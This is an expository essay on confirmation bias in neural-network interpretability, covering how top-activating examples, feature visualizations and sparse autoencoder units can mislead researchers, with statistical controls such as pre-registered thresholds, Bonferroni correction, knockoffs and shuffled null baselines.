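# Confirmation bias when testing for expected features with top-activating examples and feature visualizations

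## Expected features and the evidence used to confirm them

Mechanistic interpretability studies which internal quantities a trained neural network computes, what they respond to, and how they lead to its output. Much of the work is labeling parts of a network with short descriptions, such as "curves" or "mentions of coffee". Researchers often have a description in mind before they find a part that fits it. For example, a researcher who believes the network must contain something that detects coffee finds a candidate, looks at the inputs that activate it most, and sees coffee. Confirmation bias here is the tendency to choose and interpret such evidence so that it fits the description already in mind.

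### Units, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of numbers. Here, a unit is any one of those numbers that someone tries to interpret, and its activation is its value on a given input. For example, a unit in an image network might have an activation of 0 on a photograph of the sea, 2 on a dog and 9 on a cat's face. A unit "fires" when its activation is clearly above zero.

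The network's own neurons are the obvious units to study, and early work found some that matched human concepts. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to two or more unrelated properties (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). For example, a neuron might fire on both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The label "cat faces" would then describe only some of its firings.

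One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. For example, a layer of two neurons can store the features coffee, court rulings and rain as three arrows of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another: coffee at (0.87, 0.5), court rulings at (−0.87, 0.5) and rain at (0, −1). Projecting the layer's activations onto the coffee arrow gives 1 when only coffee is present and −0.5 when only one of the others is, so setting negative values to zero gives the right answer. This works as long as the features seldom occur together. If a text mentions both coffee and a court ruling, the projection onto the coffee arrow drops to 0.5. The second neuron is polysemantic because it takes the value 0.5 for both coffee and court rulings.

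A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo the overlap. Its first layer turns the activations into a longer list of numbers, most of which training pushes to zero. Its second layer rebuilds the original activations from that list as a sum of directions. On the toy layer above, a successful SAE would turn (0.87, 0.5) into (1, 0, 0), which represents only coffee. Each number in the list is a new unit to interpret. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines SAEs as overcomplete dictionaries, meaning that they have more entries than the layer has dimensions, and lists human labelling bias among their main limitations. The reconstruction is also imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million units for OpenAI's GPT-4. When the SAE's output replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained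 with a tenth of the computing power.

### The usual first look

To get top-activating examples, a researcher runs a dataset through the network, records the unit's activation on every input, and keeps the five or twenty inputs with the highest activations. Someone then looks for what these have in common. In a user study for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people first saw five top images for each of two SAE units, with scores for the patches that activated the unit, and had to name the concept. The researchers had picked one unit for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. The exercise, which also included scoring ten more images per unit, took 25 minutes on average for the two units. Because this work is slow for people, language models now do much of it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a typical procedure: retrieve the top examples, condense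 them into a summary of the evidence, and have a model turn the summary into a short label.

Feature visualization generates an input instead of finding one. It starts from random pixels, computes how each pixel must change to raise the unit's activation, changes them all slightly, and repeats. Without a penalty for unnatural images, this tends to produce patterns that look like noise. Researchers therefore maximize a(x) − λR(x), where a(x) is the activation on image x, R(x) is the penalty (for large jumps between neighbouring pixels, for instance), and λ is its weight.

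Both methods work on almost any unit and need no labelled data. They also produce pictures, which Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, regard as part of the problem. A striking picture can make viewers feel strongly that they understand the network, whether or not the picture represents it faithfully. It can also lead them to assume that the picture is typical of what the unit does, that the unit handles a distinct part of the task, and that the whole network works the same way.

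### Where the expectation comes from

Many expected features come from earlier reports. For example, researchers described curve detectors in one image network and then looked for them in others. More recently, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports a search across several models and question-answering datasets for "H-neurons", a small set of neurons whose activations predict when a language model will make something up. The search found highly predictive neurons, and suppressing them shifted accuracy more than random baselines did. But the selected neurons were representatives of larger correlated groups, and no neuron was selected for all three datasets. Someone looking for hallucination neurons would have found some with each dataset, and could only have learned that they weren't the same ones by comparing the searches.

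Expectations about features can also come from theory. If a language model solves problems step by step, it seems to follow that some units must represent reasoning, and researchers have searched SAEs for them. Sometimes the expectation is part of the experiment. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) fixed in advance which topics mattered in its data, had a language model label the units that its method selected, and took the match between labels and topics as face validity. The paper rightly points out that a mismatch would have counted against the method, but its standard for a match was loose. One label described an exact title phrase about import values for fruit and vegetables, and it was accepted as evidence for the topics of trade and agricultural foodstuffs, even though detecting one recurring phrase is much narrower than detecting trade.

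### Confirmation bias as a way of testing

The classic experiment on confirmation bias comes from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule, and asked them to discover it by writing down other triples, with their reasons. He told them after each triple whether it conformed, and they were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". One student tried 8 10 12, 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5, was told that each one conformed, and announced that the rule was to add two.

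Six students got the rule right at their first announcement. For each student, Wason calculated the ratio of triples that contradicted the student's current idea to triples that agreed with it. The ratio averaged 1.79 among those six and 0.24 among the 22 whose first announcement was wrong. The unsuccessful students also stopped sooner, after 3.7 triples on average against 8. Getting a "no" did not necessarily show them that their idea was wrong. For example, 6 4 2 breaks the true rule, but it also breaks "add two each time", so the "no" is consistent with that wrong idea. Only a triple that breaks "add two each time" and still gets a "yes" can refute it.

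Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that testing cases expected to fail is not always the right strategy. Wason's students followed a "positive test strategy", in which people examine cases where they expect the property or know it to be present. Whether this misleads them depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. In Wason's task, the obvious guess lies wholly inside the true rule, so every positive test gets the answer "yes". If the rule had been narrower than the guess, only positive tests could have exposed the error.

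For a unit, the hypothesis is the set of inputs that have the labelled property, and the truth is the set of inputs on which the unit fires. To run a positive test on a unit labelled "coffee", a researcher can either write new texts about coffee and check whether the unit fires, or take texts on which it fires and check whether they are about coffee. Klayman and Ha's analysis gives the following results for this unit.

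| How the unit really behaves | Can new coffee texts refute the label? | Can texts that make the unit fire refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on all coffee texts and on other things too | No | Yes |
| Fires only on some coffee texts, such as those about espresso | Yes | No |
| Fires on some coffee texts and on some other things | Yes | Yes |
| Never fires on coffee texts | Yes | Yes |
| Fires on coffee texts and nothing else | Nothing to refute | Nothing to refute |

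Positive testing is often more efficient than negative testing because most properties are rare. Suppose 1,000 texts in a million mention coffee, and the unit fires on 1,000 texts, 800 of which mention coffee. Testing a random text that mentions coffee reveals an error one time in five, compared with about one time in 5,000 for a random text that doesn't. In general, if the property occurs in a share p of all inputs and the unit fires on the same share, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to reveal an error as a negative test, or 999 times in this example.

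The calculation assumes that the label covers about as many texts as the unit fires on, but a polysemantic unit fires on many texts outside its label. Suppose the unit fires on all 1,000 coffee texts and on 4,000 others. No coffee text will then be evidence against the label, and a researcher who also tries twenty random texts without coffee still has a 92% chance of finding none that activate the unit.

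Top-activating examples can make the coffee label look right even though four in five of the unit's firings have nothing to do with coffee. A handful of firings picked at random would quickly show that the label is wrong, but if coffee drives the unit hardest, the first twenty examples will all be about coffee. These examples show what inputs look like when activation is high, but not what the unit does at lower activations. A list of firings also can't show how often coffee appears without activating the unit, because it leaves those texts out. Feature visualization gives an even narrower view, since it shows a single artificial input at the extreme of activation.

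Using a language model for this work doesn't remove the habit. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) gave eleven models a version of Wason's task, and they mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess (positive tests). Prompts encouraging them to seek counterexamples raised their average success from 42% to 56%. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tested twelve models with word categories instead of numbers and found a correlation of −0.78 between a model's share of positive tests and its success. The stronger reasoning models relied on positive tests much less. The rules in both games tend to be broader than the obvious guess, so the results are relevant to feature labels that are too narrow. They also matter mainly when a model chooses its own tests, because a model that only reads the top examples it is given can't test other inputs.

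### How readily people accept a visual explanation

Wason's students chose their own evidence, but people who read about a unit usually get the claim and the picture together. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this situation with 950 people recruited online, 50 for each of 19 studies. In the "agreement" task, participants saw an image classifier's prediction with a visual explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The explanations were either heatmaps over the image or matches with patches from training images. The bird photographs came without species names, so participants had to rely on the explanation.

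In HIVE, participants accepted 66.0% to 75.6% of correct predictions and 53.6% to 67.2% of incorrect ones across four explanation methods. With GradCAM, a widely used heatmap method, the rates were 72.4% and 67.2%, so the heatmaps did little to help participants tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It could equally be a general tendency to say yes, since the study had no comparison group without explanations and the participants had no theory of their own to defend. HIVE also didn't test explanations of single units, so for those its results are only a warning that people tend to accept a claim when a picture is shown beside it.

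The weakness was easier to see when participants saw four predictions side by side, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. When the classifier had been right, they picked correctly 71.2% of the time with GradCAM and between 33.8% and 54.5% of the time with the other methods, against 25% for guessing. When the classifier had been wrong, the GradCAM figure fell to 26.4%. Participants had to compare rival explanations in this task, which they don't have to do when they see only a single plausible one.

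### Four places where expectation enters

In a test of a unit, expectation can affect the choice of unit, of data, of examples and of label.

A large SAE has so many units that someone looking for a particular feature can keep searching until they find a unit whose top-activating examples fit. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating even the type of object being studied (neuron, SAE unit or circuit) as a hypothesis that evidence may overturn. The features showcased in papers make the problem worse because, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) warns, they may not be representative of the other units.

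The dataset limits what the top examples can show. In a collection of café reviews, a unit for hot liquids and a unit for coffee could have the same top twenty examples. Sharkey and colleagues note that annotators interpreted the same directions in BERT, a 2018 language model, in dramatically different ways depending on the dataset.

Researchers then choose how many examples to look at, which part of the ranking to take them from, and which to print. Leavitt and Morcos warn that this invites cherry-picking, intentional or not, and that researchers can read their own ideas into the images they inspect, as people do in a Rorschach test.

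The label is the easiest part of the test to adjust. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticizes existing methods for assuming that every concept a model generates for a neuron is accurate, and Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has often treated such hypotheses as conclusions. Rewording can also protect a label from contrary evidence. When told that their rule was wrong, three of Wason's students announced the same rule again in different words. Similarly, a researcher who hasn't decided beforehand what the label "coffee" excludes can widen it to "coffee and cafés" and then to "hot drinks and the places that serve them" as examples that don't fit turn up.

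## Stating the hypothesis and choosing the unit to test

Researchers can avoid widening a label to fit counterexamples by writing down, before testing, what the label covers and which results would count against it. But many natural ways of stating a hypothesis about a network leave no result that could count against it.

### From a vague hypothesis to a strong one

Leavitt and Morcos demonstrate the repair on a hypothesis about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one property. They start from the claim that these neurons are the "foundation" of how deep networks function. The claim is very weak because nobody has said what being a foundation would involve. The best opposite they can formulate, that the neurons are not the foundation, is just as vague.

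Their second version is that if feature selectivity is important, researchers should find feature-selective neurons. This version can fail, because a search might find none. Leavitt and Morcos still consider it weak, because it leaves open how many such neurons would turn up by chance and whether they could exist in a network that doesn't need them. A researcher who looks for an expected coffee unit and finds one has tested this kind of hypothesis.

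The third version predicts that if selectivity is necessary for the best test accuracy, ablating (removing) selective neurons should lower accuracy. The strong version also specifies where accuracy should fall and by how much. Ablating curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. The strong version also includes an alternative, that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons, in which case removing those directions should do more damage than removing single neurons.

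The main advantage of the strong version is that the evidence could favor a specific rival hypothesis over it. Leavitt and Morcos still slightly overstate what it can test. They write that it separates necessity from sufficiency, but both of its experiments only remove things, and elsewhere in the paper they acknowledge that ablating single neurons can't test sufficiency.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that researchers make assumptions even when they begin without a hypothesis, by describing a network's parts and working upwards. Researchers who prefer this approach still have to decide which parts to study and which inputs to use. For example, choosing to study neurons assumes that the network's concepts correspond to individual neurons, which would be false under superposition. If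 researchers state such an assumption openly, they can test it.

### What "this unit detects coffee" claims

The sentence "this unit detects coffee" combines four claims, and each can be false while the others are true.

| Claim | Rival hypothesis | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The unit responds to coffee itself | It responds to something that often accompanies coffee, such as cafés | It fires more often on café texts without coffee than on coffee texts without cafés |
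| It responds to all kinds of coffee | It responds only to espresso | It fires on fewer than 80% of texts about instant coffee, coffee beans or any other kind listed beforehand |
| It responds to nothing else | It is polysemantic | More than 10 of 100 randomly chosen firings have nothing to do with coffee |
| The network uses it | The unit carries the information, but the output doesn't depend on it | Ablating it changes predictions on coffee texts no more than ablating comparable random units does |

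Twenty top-activating examples that all mention coffee leave all four claims open, so each claim needs a test of its own.

The thresholds in the table are arbitrary, and another researcher could defend 70% instead of 80%. But a researcher has to set them before seeing the results, because someone who has just seen the unit fire on 74% of the instant-coffee texts will easily find 70% reasonable. If the unit fails on instant coffee, the researcher may relabel it "espresso", but then has to test the new label on new data, since the label came from the old data.

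*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) set a rule in advance for whether to keep its title. The paper uses SAE units, with extra weight on rare ones, to match corresponding items in areas such as program code and formal mathematics. It would keep the title if this method significantly beat a random dictionary of the same size on at least 12 of 16 results. If the random dictionary came within noise of the SAE on at least 8, the paper would describe its contribution as rarity weighting instead.

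The rule is a real commitment, since the title depended on the result, but it doesn't cover 9, 10 or 11 clear wins. In those cases, the researchers would have to decide after seeing the data. The random dictionary was also an imperfect comparison. It averaged about as many active units per input as the SAE (122.6 against 127.8), but its median was only 50, and 11% of its units never fired on the calibration sample.

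### How many matches chance produces

Suppose a researcher searches an SAE with 16,384 units for one that detects coffee, and no such unit exists. If the researcher would still accept the top examples of one unit in a thousand as a match, perhaps because several of them mention breakfast, the search produces 16,384 × 0.001 ≈ 16 false matches on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^16,384, which is above 99.9999%.

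If the researcher retests the 16 on independent data, and each again has a 0.001 chance of passing, about 0.016 will pass on average, so roughly one search in 60 would end with a false coffee unit. The result depends heavily on how strict the reader is. If the reader accepts one unit in a hundred by chance, the search produces 164 matches, and 1.6 pass the retest on average.

The second factor of 0.001 applies only if whatever made a unit look right the first time doesn't tend to recur. Splitting one dataset in half doesn't ensure this. Suppose the dataset contains 200 pages from one coffee retailer with the same delivery notice, and a unit responds to that notice. Each half will contain about 100 of these pages, so the unit will pass both times. If half of the 16 chance matches have causes like this, 8 of them will pass the second test instead of 0.016. Using the same eager reader for both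 tests causes a similar problem, since someone who accepts breakfast texts once will probably accept them again.

Held-out data should therefore come from a different source, and nobody should look at it until the unit, the label and the pass mark are final. It can be used only once, because if the first candidate fails and the researcher tries the other fifteen on the same texts, those texts become part of the search. Even good held-out data rules out only coincidental matches. A unit that responds to cafés will still pass a test for coffee, because the two appear together in almost any collection of texts.

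Readers also need to know how large the search was, including every layer and label wording the researcher tried. Testing five wordings on three layers of 16,384 units each gives 245,760 opportunities for a match. At a chance match rate of 1 in 1,000, about 246 matches would occur by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that searching without correcting for multiple comparisons can turn up nominally significant correlations in a network that has learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. In the paper's version, researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights and correlated directions in each layer with whether the review was positive. Some of the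 correlations had p < 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction easily handles this case by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. A search over 16,384 units would then need p-values below 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. According to the paper, its salmon correlations would probably fail such a test. Effects that clearly exceed chance but are no larger than in a network with random weights are harder to catch. A multiple-testing correction doesn't remove them, and the only way to detect them is to run the same search on a randomized network.

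### Controlling the share of false finds

The Bonferroni correction is so strict that it can discard real units along with false ones. The alternative is to tolerate some false finds but control their expected share among everything a search selects, which is called the false discovery rate. Enkhbayar (2025) did this in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* with "knockoffs", fake copies of the units.

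Each fake imitates how its original varies together with the other units, but the procedure creates it without using the answers, which in this study were whether film reviews were positive or negative. A classifier then receives the originals and the fakes together and learns a weight for each. Let W be the size of a unit's weight minus the size of its fake's weight. A unit that has nothing to do with sentiment is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it. The number of units with W ≤ −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant units have W ≥ t. For a target rate of 10%, the method takes the smallest t for which

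(1 + number of units with W ≤ −t) / (number of units with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

and selects every unit with W ≥ t.

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE for one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 review sentences. Enkhbayar kept the 512 of the SAE's 32,768 units with the highest average activation, and the method selected 129 of them at t = 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 units scored lower than their fakes by that margin.

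The paper overinterprets these numbers in three places. It suggests that researchers could report that at most 10% of the 129 selected units are false positives, but the 10% limit applies to the average over repetitions, and any single list can exceed it. It also describes the other 75% of the 512 units as noise or spurious correlation, but a relevant unit can go unselected, particularly when the classifier tends to give weight to only one of two units carrying the same information. Finally, the paper calls units that lost to their fakes misleading, although about half of the irrelevant units should lose by chance.

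Enkhbayar's use of the method also has limits. The guarantee depends on modelling the activations correctly, but the fakes come from a Gaussian (bell-curve) model, which fits poorly when most units are zero on most inputs. Keeping only the most active units may also have removed rare but informative ones, since one of the strongest finds fired on just 5% of inputs. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on its training data, and the study covers one layer of one model.

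A knockoff test finds only statistical association, which is its most important limit for someone testing a label. It can show that a unit's activation helps predict sentiment, but a unit that responds to the word "boring" would also pass, and so would one that has no effect on the network's output.

### Selected examples in the early circuits work

Early work on circuits, which are groups of connected units that carry out a recognizable step, lacked corrections of this kind. Around 2020, researchers tried to reverse-engineer the image classifier InceptionV1 by studying its circuits. Critics complained that the papers relied on chosen examples and did not correct for the many hypotheses the researchers could have tested. The published visualizations were also clearer than typical ones from the same kind of network.

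The number of possible hypotheses grows quickly as circuits include more neurons. If a circuit consists of one neuron from each of three layers with 500 neurons each, there are 125 million candidates, and some will look meaningful by accident.

Exploration does have to be selective, because researchers can't look for good hypotheses without preferring promising examples. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements. Critics of the circuits work also value exploration, as long as researchers present it as exploratory.

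A stronger reply is that, for curve detectors, the researchers used several independent methods to test the neurons they had selected, and even critics accept that these tests left little room for doubt. If the claim is only that InceptionV1 contains curve detectors, one well-tested family is enough, however the researchers first noticed it.

But the defence covers only the tested family. The papers also used their examples to support the broader view that networks generally consist of understandable features and circuits. Evidence for that view would have to come from units picked at random, with the failures counted too.

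### The missing curve detectors

The curve detectors also suggested an unusually specific feature to look for. Each neuron responds to curves of a particular orientation, but some orientations had no neuron. If the network represents these orientations in superposition, an SAE should find units for them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on five early layers to test this.

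She found units that closely matched the known curve neurons and others that filled several of the gaps. She checked them by measuring their responses to artificial curves with a range of orientations and radii. Filling a known gap is better evidence than finding another curve detector, because the unit had to respond at a particular orientation. However, the paper doesn't present filling the gaps as a prediction fixed in advance, and it shows only some of the new detectors.

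It also leaves open how easily a gap could fill by chance. The SAE for the layer with the curve detectors has eight times as many units as the part of the layer it decomposes, and the paper doesn't report how many of them Gorton inspected. A rival hypothesis is that a unit filling a gap only mixes neighbouring curve neurons. If one neuron responds most strongly to curves at 30 degrees and its neighbour to curves at 60, and both respond to a fairly wide range, a mixture of the two can respond most strongly at 45 degrees even if the network has no separate feature there. A good comparison would run the same search over random mixtures of curve neurons and count how many gaps they fill. Partly random SAEs would be another useful comparison, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that they came within 3–8% of fully trained ones on one test of how well a few units predict a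 concept.

InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations, which looks like two features in superposition. The SAE split it into two single-curve units but, unexpectedly, also produced a third unit that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that the third unit was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the double-curve unit's maximum activation fell and the single-curve units' maximum activations rose.

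The third unit would have been easy to dismiss without this check. The outcome fits her suspicion but doesn't prove it, because a stronger penalty changes how an SAE divides up activations without necessarily bringing that division closer to the network's own.

Gorton calls the paper a very early report made up of examples. She thinks the examples are representative but doesn't aim to defend this systematically at this stage. The study therefore makes a good case that some of the missing detectors exist, but it can't show how often SAEs recover missing features in general.

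### Looking for the same feature in a second model

Researchers who have found a curve detector or a coffee unit in one model often look for its counterpart in another model, or in a second SAE for the same model. They usually compare the original with every unit in the second model or SAE and keep the best match. This always produces a match, even if no real counterpart exists, and the match looks familiar because they chose it for its resemblance to the original.

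For example, if we compare one direction in a 512-dimensional space with 16,384 random directions, the cosine similarities (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) will average about 0, but the highest will be about 0.18. A best match of 0.18 is therefore no evidence of a shared feature, even though it is about four standard deviations above the average.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić analysed the same effect in comparisons between whole layers in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Researchers often compare every layer in one model with every layer in another and report the highest similarity. Even for unrelated models, this maximum tends to rise with the number of layer pairs, M. Its expected value is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), where μ is the average chance similarity, σ measures its spread and C is a constant. Deeper models can therefore seem more alike just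 because they have more layers to compare.

Their solution is to repeat the selection on data with no real relationship. They shuffle which input in one model corresponds to which input in the other, then recompute all the similarities and take the maximum again. The observed maximum counts as evidence only if it exceeds most of the shuffled maxima. Correcting each pair separately before taking the maximum doesn't work, because the maximum is still inflated.

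The correction changed a prominent earlier result, that image and language models become more alike as they become more capable. In 204 pairs of such models, calibration lowered the correlation between capability and one measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure of whether the models agree on which inputs are near neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) has since adopted the procedure of taking the maximum after each shuffle.

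Studies of individual units don't always do this. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) took 50 SAE units from each of two models and found each unit's best match in the other model. It then compared the average similarity of these best matches with a random baseline, which was the average of all 2,500 similarities. But the best of 50 similarities will exceed the average even for unrelated units. If chance similarities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 50 will be about 0.11.

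By contrast, *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) shifted one model's responses in time for each null comparison and then repeated the whole matching. The matching paired units from different models by how similarly they responded over 13,383 segments of the television series *Friends*. Shifting preserves the tendency of neighbouring segments to produce similar activations, which ordinary shuffling would destroy. The paper also corrected for testing three pairs of models.

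The choice of null determines what a match can show.

| Null comparison | What a better match in the real data suggests |
|---|---|
| Shuffle which inputs correspond | The two units tend to respond to the same inputs |
| Replace the second model's units with random mixtures of them | The match is specific to a unit, and an arbitrary direction wouldn't do as well |
| Replace the second model with an untrained copy | Training produced the match |

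*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five versions of the language model GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point. For each neuron in one version, the researchers found the most correlated neuron in each of the others, over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. From each of these correlations, they subtracted the highest correlation that the same search found among random mixtures of the other version's neurons, then averaged the differences. In the medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5. A researcher who predicts that a particular neuron will reappear in another model should therefore expect to be wrong most of the time, even when the models differ only in their random starting point.

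The count depends on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues say that no threshold is principled. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis with the small GPT-2 and found that 11.3% of neurons passed at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. Researchers hoping to show that features are universal, or that they aren't, could choose a threshold that favors their view, so the threshold belongs in the written hypothesis.

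The result also depends on the matching rule. If each unit in the first model is paired with its best match in the second, several units can end up with the same match. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) therefore counts mainly mutual matches, where each of two units is the other's best match. One-to-one matching also prevents duplicates, but it can pair a unit with a poor match when no good one exists. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found this when it matched two SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. For the language model Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of their units, and the rest were paired with relatively unrelated ones.

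An expected feature that is missing from one SAE may appear in another trained on the same model. A researcher who trains several SAEs until one contains the feature has had more chances to find it, and should report all of them. A suitable measure, from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), is the share of other training runs in which a unit reappears with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

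Recurrence across models can be informative with suitable controls. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) described each of 162 image models by 50 dimensions, matched these one-to-one between models, and corrected the scores with shuffled images. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored near the bottom of the scale. People judged 78% of the least shared dimensions uninterpretable, but only 4% of the most shared ones. They based these judgements on each dimension's top 64 images, so the result shows that shared dimensions have more coherent top examples, but not how those dimensions behave on other images.

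Two units that match in direction or activation may still affect their networks differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both the number of matched pairs with high cosine similarity and the number with similar effects on the output when ablated. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs with similar effects was higher at layer 11 than at layer 6.

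## Checking top-activating examples against other datasets and random baselines

After writing down a hypothesis and choosing a candidate unit, a researcher usually looks first at the unit's top-activating examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much these examples can depend on the dataset. They ran 164,246 Quora questions through BERT and looked at the ones that most activated neuron 221 in its final layer. The top questions were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles.

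Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia passages, the top examples began with dates and reported events, such as an air battle in 1940 and talks about a football stadium in 2006. Among sentences from online novels, the top examples described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Each of the three datasets alone would have supported a confident label, but the labels have nothing in common.

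### The experiment with BERT

To find out whether neuron 221 was typical, the team used 624,712 sentences from four datasets: the three above and a random sample of Wikipedia. They represented each sentence by x, the list of 768 numbers that BERT's final layer computes at the marker opening the input, and treated each position in the list as a neuron. The activation along a direction v is the dot product x·v. For a single neuron, v has a 1 in that neuron's position and 0 everywhere else. A random direction mixes all the neurons in arbitrary proportions.

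Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, where a pattern was any property that at least three of the ten shared. Two people judged each set. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Set of ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for 25 neurons | 80% | 8% | 12% |
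| Top examples for 33 random directions | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| 29 random sets | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Top-activating sentences clearly had more in common than random sentences did, but this was as true for random directions, which there was no reason to think meaningful, as it was for neurons. The patterns were also equally strong, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for the random sets in which annotators found a pattern. Across the four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

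The samples were small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. A standard calculation gives 95% intervals of 61–91% for neurons, 66–91% for random directions and 6–31% for random sets. The experiment could therefore have missed an advantage of nearly 20 percentage points for neurons over random directions.

The disagreements between annotators matter for anyone who labels units alone. Individual annotators saw a pattern in 19 of 58 viewings of random sentences (33%). Counting only the patterns that both annotators found cut the rate to 14%.

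The 82% is the chance that a random direction shows some pattern. The chance that it shows a particular expected feature, such as coffee, is much lower. A match is therefore much stronger evidence when the researcher chose both the label and the unit in advance than when they found the unit by searching, because a large search produces some matches by chance.

### Why almost any direction looks meaningful

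Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. One is that the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, distinct enough that a linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset with high accuracy. If the Quora questions were in the west of a map and the novels in the east, a neuron might measure how far north a sentence lies. The northernmost question and the northernmost line from a novel would still be far apart, so there would be no reason for them to resemble each other.

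This explains why the pattern changes between datasets, but not why there is a pattern at all. The paper's explanation for that is that neighbouring sentences tend to be similar. The sentences at the far end of any direction may well be neighbours, and if so they will share a topic even if that topic doesn't become more common along the direction.

To test this, the team compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two sets of distances averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without (p = 0.0004). The paper concludes that the patterns come primarily from local similarity. The difference supports some contribution from local similarity, but the overlap is too small, even for directions with a pattern, to show that it is the primary source.

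A few unusual sentences also filled many of the top places. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest took 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Someone looking for a neuron for songs would have found many candidates. The illusion persisted when the team left out the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences, so outliers don't fully explain it. Checking how many other units share a candidate's top examples is still worthwhile.

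The remaining cause is the six annotators, whose averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction. Part of that spread may come from the directions themselves, since the annotators didn't all judge the same ones. But a nearly threefold difference suggests that some people see patterns much more readily than others, even when they aren't looking for a particular one.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

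The paper distinguishes three ways in which BERT could represent a concept such as maths. If maths is a global concept, sentences about maths become more common along a particular direction from any starting point. If it is a dataset-level concept, this happens only within the region that one dataset occupies. If it is a local concept, sentences about maths form a cluster, but no direction leads to steadily more of them. Labelling a unit "maths" normally implies a global concept, but the top ten examples from one dataset can look the same in all three cases.

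Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore looked for global concepts by sorting a dataset's sentences by a neuron's activation, dividing them into five equal groups, and counting how often a given token appeared in each group. They called a neuron–token pair monotonic if the count rose or fell at every step. Five different counts can come in 5! = 120 orders, two of which are monotonic, so chance would make 2/120, or 1.7%, of pairs monotonic in a single dataset.

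The test covered 768 neurons and 915 tokens. Depending on the dataset, 22.7% to 29.6% of neuron-token pairs were monotonic, but only 1.9% were monotonic in all four datasets. The chance level is 1.7% for one dataset and (1/60)⁴, or about one in 13 million, for four independent datasets, so 1.9% is far above chance. It is also above the 0.5% expected if each dataset had its observed share of monotonic pairs but the datasets were unrelated.

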